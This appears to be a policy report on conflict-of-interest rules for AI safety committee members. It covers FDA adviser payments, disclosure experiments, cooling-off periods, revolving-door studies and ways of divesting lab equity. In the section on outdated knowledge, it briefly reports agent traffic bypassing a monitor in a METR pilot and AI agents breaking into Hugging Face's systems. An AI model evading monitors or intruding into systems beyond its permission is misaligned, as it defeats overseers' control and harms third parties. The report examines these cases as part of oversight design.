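Disclosure has often been incomplete. Fortune (2024) reported on a panel that assessed an Abbott heart device. Most of the advisers had received payments from Abbott or done research it funded, but the FDA didn't disclose this. A federal database linked one of them to hundreds of payments totaling almost $200,000. The FDA still checks for conflicts by reviewing a form that members fill out themselves, according to GAO's *FDA Advisory Committees* (2026).

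Some ties are indirect. Kanter and Mankowitz's *Prevalence of ties to industry-funded organizations among patient and consumer representatives* (2026) covers committee members active in advocacy groups that might take money from drug companies. Such a voter may have no personal payment to declare. The AI equivalent would be a committee member from a nonprofit that a lab helps fund.

Payments can also come after the vote. Science (2018) traced 107 doctors who had voted on 28 drugs that the FDA approved between 2008 and 2014. Later, 40 of them received more than $10,000 in payments or research support from the drugs' makers or competing firms. Of those 40, 26 got more than $100,000 and seven got more than $1 million.

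The cardiologist Jonathan Halperin voted in 2010 to approve Brilinta, AstraZeneca's drug for preventing blood clots. From 2013 to 2016, AstraZeneca and its competitors paid or reimbursed him more than $200,000 for travel, fees and consulting. Halperin said the prospect of such money had not influenced his vote, though he agreed that expecting future rewards can promote bias.

The findings don't show that companies rewarded experts for helping them, although Axios (2018) described them that way. Every drug in the sample won approval, some of the money came from competitors, and Science didn't compare doctors who voted yes with doctors who voted no. Leading cardiologists would probably get consulting work however they voted. A researcher would have to show that yes voters later earned more than equally prominent no voters.

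The payments show that a member with no financial ties on the day of the vote could reasonably expect some later, as could a reviewer who hopes to work for a lab.

### What disclosure does to the adviser

Disclosure is less burdensome than exclusion, but in experiments it has sometimes made advice worse. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) asked people to estimate the value of a jar of coins with an adviser's help. The estimators earned more for an accurate guess, while advisers with a conflict of interest earned more when the guess was high (*Keeping a Clean Reputation*).

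The advisers with a conflict of interest gave inflated figures. When they had to disclose how they were paid, they inflated the figures further, and the estimators didn't discount the advice enough to make up for it. *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2011) later tested two explanations. An adviser may exaggerate because she expects the listener to discount her advice. She may also feel less guilty about exaggerating because the listener has been warned.

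The finding that advisers give more biased advice after disclosing a conflict of interest has held up fairly well. A direct replication using house prices found the same effect. Disclosure had little or no effect on how listeners responded in the replication, but when the researcher pooled the results with those of the original study, disclosure left listeners financially worse off. In some settings, other experiments have found that advisers give less biased advice when they have to disclose.

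Members of a safety committee probably have advantages over the participants in these experiments, because they can question a tied colleague, ask for more tests, and know enough to notice a weak argument. Cain concludes in his dissertation that disclosure may help people who already have an informational advantage and hurt the consumers it is supposed to protect. If so, disclosing a member's shares would be more useful to her fellow experts than to someone reading about the committee's decision in a newspaper. It would be least useful when she is the only member who understands the lab's systems.

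The advisers in the experiments also kept advising after disclosure, so the results are not an argument against requiring members to disclose their shares to an official who can keep them off a case.

Cain also warns that people may go to some expense to avoid meeting the technical conditions for disclosure. For example, if members of a safety committee had to declare shares but not fund holdings, some might move their money into a fund invested almost entirely in AI companies.

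### How far the comparison applies to AI

The largest difference between FDA advisers and AI lab shareholders is the size of their stakes. When Lurie and colleagues wrote, the FDA automatically excluded advisers who had more than $100,000, or more than 15 per cent of their net worth, invested in an affected company. Of the 246 investments in Ackerley and colleagues' data, only two were above $100,000, and neither was in the company whose product was under review. Anthropic employees' unvested option gains alone average about $8.7 million. The drug studies therefore include almost nobody who resembles a lab shareholder, and we can't learn from them how someone votes when most of her wealth depends on the company.

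A larger stake would plausibly produce a larger bias, but these studies don't establish how fast the bias grows with the stake. Ackerley and colleagues treated all ties alike, whatever their size. In Pham-Kanter's data, the strongest effect came from advisory board seats, which involve a working relationship as well as a fee. Close contact with a company may therefore matter as much as the amount of money.

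Exclusive ties are more likely in AI because there are few labs. A cardiologist can consult for six drug companies, while a lab engineer's equity usually comes from one employer. Pham-Kanter found a bias among experts with exclusive ties like the engineer's. Buying shares in other labs to balance her interests might not reduce any bias, because people who consult for many companies may differ from other experts in ways that a share purchase wouldn't reproduce.

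A drug committee's vote is also easier to check against later events. Golec and Cooper (2015), in *FDA Advisory Committees*, compared committee votes with what investors had expected and what the FDA later decided. Gaffney (2015), in *Conflicts of Interest on FDA's Advisory Committees Don't Matter Much, Paper Finds*, reports that committees with conflicts recommended approval 70.0 per cent of the time and those without conflicts 69.1 per cent. Committees with conflicts made up most of the sample but accounted for only 13 of the 31 approvals that surprised investors.

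Neither benchmark is ideal. Investors who knew a committee was biased would expect it to vote for the drug, so a biased vote wouldn't surprise them. The FDA usually follows its committees, and when they disagree, the FDA is more likely to be the one favouring approval, according to *Association of Advisory Committee Votes With US Food and Drug Administration Decision-Making*. Agreement with the FDA may therefore mean only that both made the same mistake. As Gaffney notes, safety recalls might be a better test, but the paper didn't track them.

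An AI committee would have even less evidence of whether its votes were right. If it blocks a model, nobody finds out what the model would have done in public use. If it approves one and nothing goes wrong, the model may have been safe, or nobody may have tried the dangerous use yet. A serious accident would be informative, but the committee exists to prevent one. Researchers could still compare the votes of members with and without lab ties, but they would struggle to tell which group was right, since the members without ties could be too strict.

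None of these studies covers AI evaluators, and the state laws passed in 2026 won't produce comparable votes. Future data from drug committees may not be much better. The number of committees the FDA consulted and the number of votes it asked for both fell between 2010 and 2021. On its vaccine committee, the rate of reported conflicts has fallen from 11 per cent to zero, according to PharmaVoice, so there are no members with reported conflicts to compare with the others.

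### A study that could settle the question

A legislature that creates a safety committee could make its votes easy to study. Before each review, every member would declare the type and value of her holdings in each lab, and their share of her wealth. She would cast a sealed vote before the discussion and a public one after it. Comparing the two votes would show whether members with lab ties had persuaded their colleagues. Choosing each model's panel at random from a larger pool would also stop labs or officials from steering friendly reviewers towards particular cases.

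The main problem is how long such a study would take. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a bias as large as the one Pham-Kanter found for exclusive ties, a researcher would need about 400 votes from shareholders and 400 from members without ties, even on closely balanced questions. A committee with four shareholders among its nine members would have to review about 100 models. It would also have to let the shareholders vote on their own labs' models, creating the risk the study is supposed to measure.

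An experiment with past cases would be faster and safer. Researchers could give 40 lab shareholders and 40 experts without lab ties the same ten files of test results and ask whether each model should be released. A random half of each group would be told which lab made each model. If shareholders were more lenient only when they knew that a model came from their own lab, the tie would be the likely cause. If they were equally lenient without knowing the lab, their general outlook would be a better explanation.

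Because these votes wouldn't affect the price of anyone's shares, the experiment would measure loyalty better than financial self-interest. As in the coin-jar study, researchers could offer half of the experts a cash bonus if the model is approved, but they couldn't afford anything close to $8.7 million.

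## How long a cooling-off period should last

Entry cooling-off periods are meant to weaken loyalty to a former employer, while exit periods address the hope of a future job, so they don't have to be the same length. An exit period can also keep an official from taking confidential information about one lab straight to a rival.

A cooling-off period, however long, can't replace a rule on equity. A former Anthropic engineer who keeps her stock still gains from a decision that favours the company two years after she leaves.

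### Entry periods in American law

Federal employees already face a one-year cooling-off period when they join the government, but it applies case by case and doesn't keep anyone out of a job. Under the Office of Government Ethics' *Personal and business relationships* (2025), an employee should stay out of a matter if one of the parties is a company she worked for in the past year and a reasonable person would question her impartiality. The rule also covers companies she served as a consultant, contractor, director or trustee.

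An engineer who left Anthropic last month could therefore join the US testing centre tomorrow. She could write testing standards for the whole industry and probably test OpenAI's models, but she would normally stay out of tests of Anthropic's models for a year after she resigned. The Center for AI Policy's first bill, which was much stricter, would bar her from any senior post for three years, whichever lab's models came up for review.

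An agency official can let an expert take part before her cooling-off period ends if the government's need for her outweighs the concern about appearances. The official may consider how sensitive the matter is, how much discretion she would have and how hard it would be to give the work to someone else. The official cannot consider her reputation for honesty, which fits the view that bias can affect people without their knowing it.

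The regulation gives the example of a new Securities and Exchange Commission employee who has just left a brokerage house that the agency is investigating for insider trading. The official may be unable to justify putting him on that investigation, but might let him review one of the firm's routine filings. In another example, a tax auditor's child takes a job at the company under audit. The tax agency might let the auditor finish, because the audit is nearly complete, nobody else knows the case as well, and other people will review the result.

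An expert's vote on whether a former employer may release a model is much more like the insider trading case. Explaining that lab's logs to the committee's staff, with someone else checking the conclusions, is closer to the tax audit. A statute could let the expert explain logs well before it let them vote on a release.

The entry period is two years if the former employer gave the employee a special payment. The current regulation, republished by CustomsMobile, calls this a "covered payment"; the Code of Federal Regulations (2021) called it an "extraordinary payment". Broadly, it means a payment of more than $10,000, outside the employer's normal pay scheme, that the employer decided to make after learning about the government job. If Anthropic let an engineer's shares vest early because she was joining the testing centre, she would probably have to stay out of cases involving Anthropic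 for two years unless the agency granted a waiver.

### Exit periods in American law

The general federal exit rule, section 207 of the criminal code, mostly restricts lobbying. NIH's *One-Year Cooling Off Period for Senior Employees* explains that former senior employees may not represent anyone before their old agency for one year. The Bureau of Reclamation's *Restrictions on Post-Government Employment* describes a two-year ban on representing others in specific cases that were under the employee's responsibility during her last year. The ban is permanent for specific cases in which she took a substantial personal part.

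Under these restrictions, a government evaluator could still join OpenAI the day after she left and help train its next model, but she couldn't argue OpenAI's side of certain cases to the government.

Many evaluators would also not be covered by the one-year limit, because one of the main ways it applies is through basic pay of at least 86.5 per cent of level II of the Executive Schedule, the pay scale for top officials. In 2025 that threshold was about $195,000, almost exactly the top of the General Schedule. A public body that paid more to attract lab engineers could bring them under the limit.

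The rule for bank examiners is a better model because it bars the job itself. The Federal Register's *One year post employment restrictions for senior examiners* (2005) sets out how four banking agencies applied a law Congress passed in 2004. For one year after leaving her agency, a senior examiner may not knowingly accept pay as an employee, officer, director or consultant from certain banks she examined or from related companies. If she does, the agency must act, for example by seeking an order to remove her from the job.

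The rule applies only if she was the bank's senior examiner for at least two of her last 12 months at the agency. An examiner who moved to other work 11 months before leaving could therefore join the bank at once, having in effect served most of her cooling-off period on a public salary. The agency can also grant waivers, according to the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation's version of the rule in the eCFR, the federal government's online code of regulations.

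During a cooling-off period, bank examiners can work at thousands of other banks, but an AI evaluator who wants to work on frontier models has far fewer alternatives, particularly if she has reviewed all the leading labs. A closer match is the law for the agency that regulates Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the two giant American mortgage companies. Counsel Stack's *Limitation on subsequent employment* reproduces the rule, which bars the agency's director and better-paid staff from accepting pay from either company for two years after they leave, whether or not they helped supervise that company.

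Governors of the Federal Reserve, the American central bank, also have to wait two years after leaving before they take any post at a member bank, unless they served the full term for which they were appointed. This exception gives them a reason not to leave early for a bank job, but a full term is 14 years. If a safety committee copied the exception with three-year terms, a member could spend her last months reviewing a lab's models and join that lab a week after her term ended.

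| Person leaving | Length | What she may not do |
|---|---|---|
| Senior federal employee | 1 year | Represent anyone before her former agency |
| Federal employee responsible for a specific case | 2 years | Represent others to the government in that case |
| Senior bank examiner | 1 year | Take pay from a bank she examined |
| Senior staff of the mortgage companies' regulator | 2 years | Take pay from either company |
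| Federal Reserve governor who leaves before a full term ends | 2 years | Hold a post at a member bank |

### Whether future jobs make officials lenient

Researchers have found evidence that some officials who want a job in industry are lenient, to please a future employer, and that others are tough, to show how good they are.

*From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?* (Tabakovic and Wollmann, 2018) found that American patent examiners granted more patents to firms that later hired them. Much of this leniency extended to other firms that might have hired them, and the effects were strongest in years when firms were recruiting. The leniency led to lower-quality patents, as measured by citations from later patents.

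In *Revolving Doors on Wall Street*, Cornaggia, Cornaggia and Xia (2016) studied credit analysts who left rating agencies to work for companies they had rated. Before moving, the analysts gave their future employers higher ratings than other agencies did, but they didn't inflate the ratings of the other companies they covered.

Other studies found the opposite. *The Job Rating Game* (Kempf, 2020) found that investment banks were more likely to hire accurate rating analysts, and that analysts became more accurate when their chances of such a job improved. *The Revolving Door and the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes* (DeHaan, Kedia and colleagues, 2015) followed 336 SEC lawyers through 284 civil cases between 1990 and 2007. On average, lawyers who went on to private law firms had been associated with tougher enforcement.

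The difference may depend on what the future employer gains. A company that wants a patent or a high credit rating benefits directly from leniency. A law firm with many clients may prefer to hire someone who has won difficult cases. Kempf's result fits this explanation less well, because investment banks also benefit from generous ratings on the securities they sell.

AI labs want their own models approved, but they also need people who are good at finding flaws. An evaluator could build her reputation by being tough on Anthropic while going easy on OpenAI, where she hopes to work. An exit period should therefore cover at least every lab whose models she reviewed. If she worked at a public body that reviews all the frontier labs, the period would cover all of them, but she could still work for a university or an independent evaluator.

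Some officials also seem to give up pay rises to avoid exit rules altogether. In *Closing the Revolving Door*, Kalmenovitz, Vij and Xiao found that federal salaries bunch just below the level that triggers restrictions on later work. A safety committee's statute could prevent this by tying the exit period to the post instead of the salary.

These studies suggest that future jobs can affect decisions, but they don't tell a legislator whether a wait should last 12 months or 24.

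### What a wait costs in knowledge

An entry period makes a candidate less useful to a safety committee because her knowledge goes out of date while she waits. One measure of how fast AI changes is growth in the length of the tasks a model can complete, counted in the time a skilled person would need. If that length doubles every four months, it grows by a factor of 2^(m/4) over a wait of m months. The table also shows a slower case, with doubling every seven months.

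| Wait | Growth, doubling every 4 months | Growth, doubling every 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 2.8 times | 1.8 times |
| 12 months | 8 times | 3.3 times |
| 24 months | 64 times | 11 times |
| 36 months | 512 times | 35 times |

Suppose models could handle one-hour tasks when an engineer left her lab. In the faster case, they could handle eight-hour tasks after one year and 512-hour tasks, or about three months of full-time work, after three years. By then, a test she designed before leaving might be so easy that every model passed it.

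The calculation measures what models can do, so it doesn't show that she knows one-eighth as much after a year. Her knowledge may age faster or slower than models improve. A lab can change its monitoring software in an afternoon, which would make some of her knowledge useless even if models hadn't improved. Other knowledge lasts for years, such as how to design a fair experiment or how a product team behaves close to a launch.

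In its pilot at Anthropic, METR found that changing one setting let an agent's traffic bypass a monitor. That detail stops being useful once the company fixes the flaw, but the general lesson, that a reviewer should check which traffic a monitor doesn't cover, is still useful years later.

Recent knowledge matters most when a review is short. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* describes how METR and another evaluator, Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI investigating agents that had broken into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face. The evaluators couldn't query the model involved or directly access the relevant infrastructure data. They had so much material that they had to give much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable. Someone who had worked on OpenAI's systems that spring might have known which records to read first, and would have been more help than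 someone who had left three years earlier.

Reviewers can also learn on the job. The paper recommends continuous assessments partly because they let evaluators track changes in a lab's systems. A candidate who spent her entry period testing other labs' models would keep up with much of the field, though she would miss changes inside her old lab. She would fall further behind if the statute barred her from all oversight work while she waited.

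For an exit period, this loss of knowledge is partly an advantage. A former evaluator's confidential knowledge of Anthropic's safeguards is worth less to OpenAI once Anthropic has replaced those safeguards. A year may be long enough for many technical secrets to go out of date, but knowledge of a flaw that Anthropic hadn't fixed, or of a research idea it hadn't yet used, would lose little of its value.

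### Two moves in September 2026

On 9 September 2026, the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, announced that Paul Christiano would join its board and its Safety and Security Committee. Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026) reports that he led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021. He later worked on frontier model evaluations at the US testing centre.

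He passes most entry rules with respect to OpenAI, because he left at least two years before starting his government work in 2024. But Financial News' *OpenAI Recruits Former U.S. AI Safety Official as Director* (2026) reports that he left the body overseeing Anthropic only when he joined the government. An entry rule that counted only employment would miss this tie. The federal rule mentions trustees, but an ethics official would have to decide whether serving on a separate oversight body counted as serving Anthropic itself.

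Christiano had no exit period because he stayed on as a senior technical adviser at the testing centre. The Foundation says he will recuse himself from all OpenAI matters and all model evaluations. This is broader than the recusal in AEF-1, the evaluators' voluntary standard, which wouldn't stop him from evaluating a rival's model. It also means he can no longer help the government test frontier models, which is his area of expertise.

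The case for a longer wait depends partly on the job he took. His committee oversees safety and security across OpenAI, so its work partly resembles his earlier public work. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) puts the risk of catastrophic loss of control of AI at 4 per cent over the next year and 15 per cent over the next three. He describes these as subjective beliefs, not the results of a model. On his figures, a 12-month exit period would have kept him off the committee during a year with more than a quarter of the three-year risk.

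A legislature could make an exception for people who join a lab's safety board, but a lab could then use those seats to reward friendly officials. The exception would be safer if it barred shares and any move to a commercial job at the lab for the rest of the exit period. A ban on accepting pay, like the one for bank examiners, might not cover an unpaid board seat.

The other case, in Britain, concerned advice and research funding rather than model testing. Matt Clifford wrote the government's AI Opportunities Action Plan and advised two prime ministers. Dnews' *Περιστρεφόμενες θύρες*, a Greek report on the revolving door, notes that he joined Anthropic about a year after leaving Downing Street. He was still chair of the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public body that funds high-risk research, and planned to stay on.

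The government had already approved the arrangement when the Anthropic appointment became public on 2 September. The science minister, McDonald (2026), wrote to Parliament that officials learned of Clifford's plans on 31 July and agreed safeguards in August. Clifford would recuse himself from decisions that could benefit Anthropic, and neither he nor ARIA could use inside information to help the company.

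Two days later, Chi Onwurah, chair of the Commons science committee, called it a "clear conflict of interest" in a letter and asked whether any conflict would be too serious for recusal to resolve (House of Commons, *AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026). By 6 September, Clifford had decided to resign. The Guardian described him as forced out under pressure from MPs, while he presented the decision as his own (Stan, *Matt Clifford quits ARIA*, 2026). *Matt Clifford resigns as Aria chair over Anthropic role* (Times Higher Education, 2026) reports that Onwurah thought "questions remain".

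Clifford was to stay on as chair until 6 November, while the government department that sponsors ARIA began arranging to appoint a successor. During that time ARIA could not agree any partnerships with Anthropic and had to report to the department every fortnight on its use of the safeguards. In his reply, McDonald didn't identify any conflict too serious to be handled by recusal, but he asked officials to consider how to strengthen the process.

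An exit period should start when a person leaves her last relevant public post. Otherwise, she can serve it while still holding another such post. If a 12-month exit period had started when Clifford left Downing Street, it would have ended at about the time he joined Anthropic, whereas if it had started when he left ARIA, he would have had to wait until November 2027.

Clifford's new job is to deal with governments outside North America. Tom Brake, who runs the campaign group Unlock Democracy, told Dnews that taking inside knowledge of AI policy to a company so soon gives the company an enormous advantage. Limits on lobbying would address this concern fairly directly, because much of the advantage comes from knowing officials and their plans. They would do little about an evaluator who joined a lab's engineering team and never spoke to the government.

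Neither man decided whether a company could release a model, so their cases don't show what a member of a safety committee would do. But they suggest that labs are interested in hiring people from public posts. According to Financial News, Dean Ball, who proposed limits on industry staff in private certifying bodies, advised the White House in 2025 and joined OpenAI in July 2026.

### Comparing 6, 12, 24 and 36 months

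Suppose an evaluator earns $195,200 in government and could earn $500,000 at a lab. If she could start at the lab at once, she would earn an extra $1.52 million over the five years after she leaves government. A 12-month exit period, during which she earns her old salary elsewhere, would reduce that financial incentive by only a fifth.

The wait also makes the oversight post less attractive. Someone who leaves a lab for a two-year public post gives up $609,600 in pay even without an exit period.

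| Exit period | Extra lab pay left over five years | Pay given up for a two-year post, including the wait |
|---|---|---|
| None | $1.52 million | $0.61 million |
| 6 months | $1.37 million | $0.76 million |
| 12 months | $1.22 million | $0.91 million |
| 24 months | $0.91 million | $1.22 million |
| 36 months | $0.61 million | $1.52 million |

If a lenient review raised her chance of getting the job by ten percentage points, it would be worth about $152,000 to her with no exit period, $122,000 with a 12-month one and $91,000 with a 24-month one. These figures leave out lab shares, which could make the incentive several times larger. They also hold only if the lab would still want her after the wait. If her skills had gone out of date or the lab had filled the post, even a short exit period could remove most of the incentive.

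Six months is probably too short a cooling-off period, whether an expert is joining a committee from a lab or leaving to work for one. A new member could easily end up reviewing a model she had worked on, and a departing member could negotiate a lab job that starts six months after her last vote.

For an expert joining from a lab, 12 months seems a sensible default, applied only to votes on her former lab's models. In that time the lab can replace some of the systems she worked on, and at a company growing as fast as Anthropic, many of the staff by then would be people she had never met. California's AB 1405 also uses 12 months for people who worked on the subject of an audit. If a system she designed is still in use after 12 months, she could stay out of decisions about it for longer.

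An entry period of 24 or 36 months would weaken old loyalties further, but the committee would lose more of the expert's useful knowledge each month. The European Medicines Agency uses three years for some interests, but medicines usually take many years to develop, and frontier models change much faster. A committee that expected to have plenty of candidates without recent lab jobs could be stricter.

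A long cooling-off period is easier to justify when a member leaves the committee than when she joins, because by then she has done her work. If her knowledge goes out of date while she waits, she and her future employer are worse off, but the committee isn't. I would start with 24 months for anyone who votes on releases and 12 months for technical staff whose work other people review. The main risk is that good candidates won't apply, particularly if they see the post as a short stint between lab jobs.

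Entry periods are harder to apply to a committee inside a developer. At the US testing centre, a former Anthropic engineer can work on other labs' models while she waits. A committee inside Anthropic reviews only Anthropic's models, so she would have to spend the year elsewhere. Licensed evaluators fall in between, depending on how many clients they have and whether they can assign her to one other than Anthropic.

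### Paying people to wait

A legislature could make longer periods more acceptable by paying people while they wait. Employers in finance sometimes do this with departing staff and call it garden leave. The employee stays on the payroll but stops working, so she can't take fresh information to a competitor.

Paying departing experts while they wait would cost a public body little compared with matching lab pay. Suppose six of a testing centre's 30 experts leave each year, and each receives $195,200 a year while waiting. With a 12-month exit period, the centre would pay about $1.2 million a year. With a 24-month period, 12 people would be waiting at any time, and the centre would pay about $2.3 million a year. The larger sum is 23 per cent of the American centre's current $10 million budget, but less than 3 per cent of the $84 million budget proposed by the Institute for Progress.

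These payments would help people who couldn't manage a year without a salary, and they would weaken the argument that an exit period stops someone from earning a living. They wouldn't make up the difference between public and lab pay. Some of the money would also go to people who had never planned to join a lab, but the centre could limit this by requiring a minimum period of service and stopping the payments when someone took another job.

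Giving people other work would often be better. A departing evaluator could spend her last ten months or so training new staff or writing general testing guidance, with no access to the labs' confidential systems. She would then need only a short wait after leaving, and the public would get something for her salary. But her managers would have to know early that she planned to leave, and an evaluator hoping for a lab job would have no reason to tell them.

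The same approach works for experts who join a committee from a lab. A former lab engineer could join the committee's technical staff immediately, test other labs' models for a year, and then become eligible to vote on her old employer's models. If the committee is inside a developer, a public pool of experts could employ her during that year.

Her former lab shouldn't support her financially during the entry period. If it continued her salary or let more of her shares vest, she would depend on the company during a period meant to make her independent of it. Under the federal rules, a special payment of this kind could also extend a recusal from one year to two.

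## Whether lab equity can be sold, put in a blind trust or given up

An engineer might leave a lab for a safety committee 30 months into a four-year grant of shares worth $4 million. If the shares vest evenly and their price hasn't changed since the grant, she owns $2.5 million of them and loses the other $1.5 million when she resigns. If a rule requires her to get rid of her lab equity, she may not be able to do so quickly, particularly if the lab is still private.

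### Selling shares in a private lab

OpenAI had not gone public by the start of December 2026. Its president, Greg Brockman, said in November that he thought it would be ready to do so in 2027, according to The Standard's *OpenAI, ready to IPO in 2027, now counts majority of sales* (2026). EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026) gives the most recent expected date as the first half of that year.

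Until then, an engineer with OpenAI shares can't simply sell them to any buyer she finds. Private companies usually restrict transfers, for example by requiring the board's consent to a sale or keeping a right to buy the shares themselves. In a tender offer, the company generally decides who may buy, who may sell and how much each person can sell. If a statute gave her 90 days to divest, she could meet the deadline only with her former employer's help.

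A lab can also use this control as a threat. In May 2024, Vox reported that OpenAI had asked departing employees to sign lifelong promises not to criticise the company, and that those who refused could lose their vested equity. Company documents also gave OpenAI discretion over who could take part in tender offers. Altman said the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity, and it soon told former employees that it would not. But a committee member would still have a reason not to anger a lab that could cancel her shares or stop her from selling them, whatever happened to the share price.

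A statute could bar a lab from canceling a committee member's vested shares and require it to include her in its next tender offer, but it couldn't guarantee enough buyers. Tender offers depend on much the same investors as fundraising rounds, and EconoTimes reports that OpenAI cut its latest fundraising target to at most $20 billion, from $30 billion in September, because investors showed less interest than it had expected.

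A listing wouldn't help immediately either. If OpenAI listed at the end of June 2027 with a 180-day lock-up, a former employee might still hold some of her shares in late December. A committee that appointed her in January 2027 would have to keep her away from OpenAI's models for almost a year.

### Selling shares in a listed lab

Anthropic's shares had no public market before its IPO, according to the company's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). It listed on 19 November 2026 and raised a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). The shares now have a daily price and plenty of buyers, so the lock-up is the main obstacle to a sale.

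According to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026), most existing holders face a lock-up of up to 180 days, which would end around 17 May 2027. The lock-up can last 365 days for the co-founders and anyone with more than 0.5 per cent of the company. Financial Express reports that the founders may transfer up to 29 per cent of their holdings after about six months.

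If the engineer's $2.5 million is in Anthropic and the share price stays constant, she could sell $250,000 on the first day of trading and another $875,000 after the company's annual results in early 2027. She would still have $1.375 million, more than 90 times the $15,000 that a federal employee may hold in a listed company while taking part in a decision about it. Gulf News' *Anthropic falls up to 7% as insider selling fears grow* mentions another release on 15 December for small investors, but Mint describes only the two windows for employees.

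After those windows, most employees need a preset selling plan. According to Mint, they can adopt one only during a five-day window around the quarterly results. Someone who just missed a window could wait about three months for the next one, then another two months to sell because of the 60-day delay. Most listed companies restrict ordinary staff less. The rules may not apply to people who have already left, but an engineer who wants to sell before resigning would have to allow for them.

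A committee member who learns that the committee is about to block a model and sells her shares before the public finds out could be guilty of insider trading. She should therefore sell, or adopt a sales plan she can't change, before she sees any confidential test results. However, a plan doesn't remove her conflict while she waits. If the committee votes a week before one of her scheduled sales, she gains from an approval that lifts the price. She would need to stay out of decisions about the lab until the last sale.

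A strict deadline can also force her to sell when the price is low. Anthropic's shares opened at $111.50 and closed the next day at $88.30, about 21 per cent lower. A legislature could let her sell in several instalments to reduce the risk of selling everything at a low price, but she would have to stay out of Anthropic's cases for each extra week the sales took.

### How a blind trust works

A blind trust may look like a way around the lock-up, because she can give up control of her shares without selling them first. Federal law has a formal version, the qualified blind trust, which the Office of Government Ethics regulates. Setting one up takes five steps:

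1. The employee consults the Office, which alone can certify the trust, before she approaches a trustee.
2. She proposes a bank or investment adviser that has no compromising ties to her or her family. She may tell it that she prefers income or long-term growth, but not which industries to invest in.
3. The Office approves the trustee, checks the list of assets and certifies the trust. She then transfers the assets.
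4. The trustee decides what to sell and what to buy. It reports the total value of the trust every quarter without naming the investments.
5. When the trustee has sold all of an original holding, or its value has dropped below $1,000, it must promptly tell her.

The conflict-of-interest laws apply to each original holding until she receives that final notice, because she knows what she put in and can still be influenced by it. They don't apply to anything the trustee buys, because she doesn't know what it is.

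If the engineer puts $2.5 million of OpenAI shares into a trust and the trustee can't sell them, her conflict of interest doesn't change. She knows the trust still holds them and that she will lose money if OpenAI's value falls. If the lab were listed, she could also compare the trust's quarterly value with the share price.

The Office of Government Ethics might not certify such a trust anyway, because assets must be free of restrictions on their sale unless the trust documents describe the restriction and the Office approves it. Its model trust agreement (Office of Government Ethics, 2025) contains a similar condition. The agreement also excludes anything the employee may not legally own, so committee members could not use a qualified blind trust to keep lab shares if a statute banned them from owning any.

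Federal employees can instead set up a qualified diversified trust, which frees them from the conflict laws as soon as it takes effect. But no company may make up more than 5 per cent of the initial portfolio, and no sector more than 20 per cent. An engineer with $2.5 million of Anthropic shares would need a $50 million portfolio to meet the 5 per cent limit. The trust also may not start with shares in companies that do substantial business in the employee's main area of work, so she couldn't include them if her job was to review frontier models.

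Very few federal employees have used either kind of trust. *The Qualified Trust Program*, a 2017 guide from the Office of Government Ethics, describes them as burdensome and expensive, and generally a poor choice for people with moderate wealth or duties focused on a few industries. They suit a rich official whose decisions affect many industries, such as a cabinet secretary. An expert on a safety committee mostly makes decisions about a handful of AI companies.

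A trust could be useful once the lock-up ends. An independent trustee who knows nothing of the committee's work can choose when to sell, so nobody can accuse the engineer of using inside information to time the sale. But the engineer would have to stay out of cases involving the lab until the trustee had sold the shares. After the sale, most people could put the money in a broad fund, which costs much less than running a trust.

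The federal scheme does not cover members of a developer's internal committee or staff of a licensed evaluator. They could have a lawyer write a private trust on similar terms, but the statute would have to appoint someone to approve the trustee and enforce the limits on communication, because otherwise a member could name an old friend as trustee and keep choosing her own investments.

### Deferring the tax on a sale

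Selling can leave an expert with a large tax bill in a year when her salary has fallen. Suppose her shares were worth $1 million when they vested and $2.5 million when she joined the government. She would normally have already paid income tax on the $1 million, so her capital gain from selling would be $1.5 million. At the top federal rate of 20 per cent, she would owe $300,000, before any surtaxes or state tax.

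Some federal employees who have to sell property because of a conflict of interest can postpone that tax bill by getting a certificate of divestiture from the Office of Government Ethics. They must put the money into US government bonds or diversified funds within 60 days of the sale. The engineer could invest the full $2.5 million and pay the tax on her gain when she sold the new investments. To get a certificate, she would also have to agree to sell any related property that creates a conflict, although she could keep an amount small enough to fall under a federal exemption.

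The Office can't issue a certificate for property that someone has already sold. In one of its examples, a nominee for a Defense Department post sells her shares, as senators asked, straight after a Senate hearing but before the Senate confirms her, so she can't defer the tax. Experts would also lose the deferral under a flat rule that made them sell their lab shares before appointment. It would be kinder to let the engineer take the job first, then request the certificate, and stay out of the lab's cases until she had sold.

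Certificates are less useful for many stock options because they don't cover gains taxed as ordinary income. In another example, a Commerce Department employee has to sell shares he acquired by exercising options, but he can't get a certificate because the gain counts as ordinary income. Whether an Anthropic employee has the same problem depends on the type of option and when she exercised it.

Most of these experts couldn't get a certificate of divestiture, whatever they owned. The rules exclude special government employees, the temporary staff who often serve on federal advisory committees. They also exclude state employees, as the Office of Government Ethics' *Individuals Eligible for Certificates of Divestiture* (1995) confirms. Members of a developer's committee and staff of a private evaluator don't qualify either, because they don't work for the executive branch. Certificates would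 mainly help regular employees of a body like the US testing centre, and their spouses and minor or dependent children.

Congress could extend the relief to anyone who sells lab shares to serve on a safety committee, but a state could defer only its own tax. Unless the law changes, a part-time federal adviser may have to pay $300,000 in tax to take a post that occupies a few weeks a year.

### What can happen to unvested shares

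The engineer can't sell her remaining $1.5 million of shares because she doesn't own them yet. When she resigns, she may forfeit them, the lab may let them keep vesting, or it may let them all vest at once.

Giving up equity ends the tie most completely. Axios' *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* reports that Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher worried about AI safety, resigned in September 2026 after four months. He said staff had to stay for six months before any equity vested, so he left with none. "I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation," he told Axios. Collin Burns, another former Anthropic researcher, also gave up equity when he left for the US testing centre.

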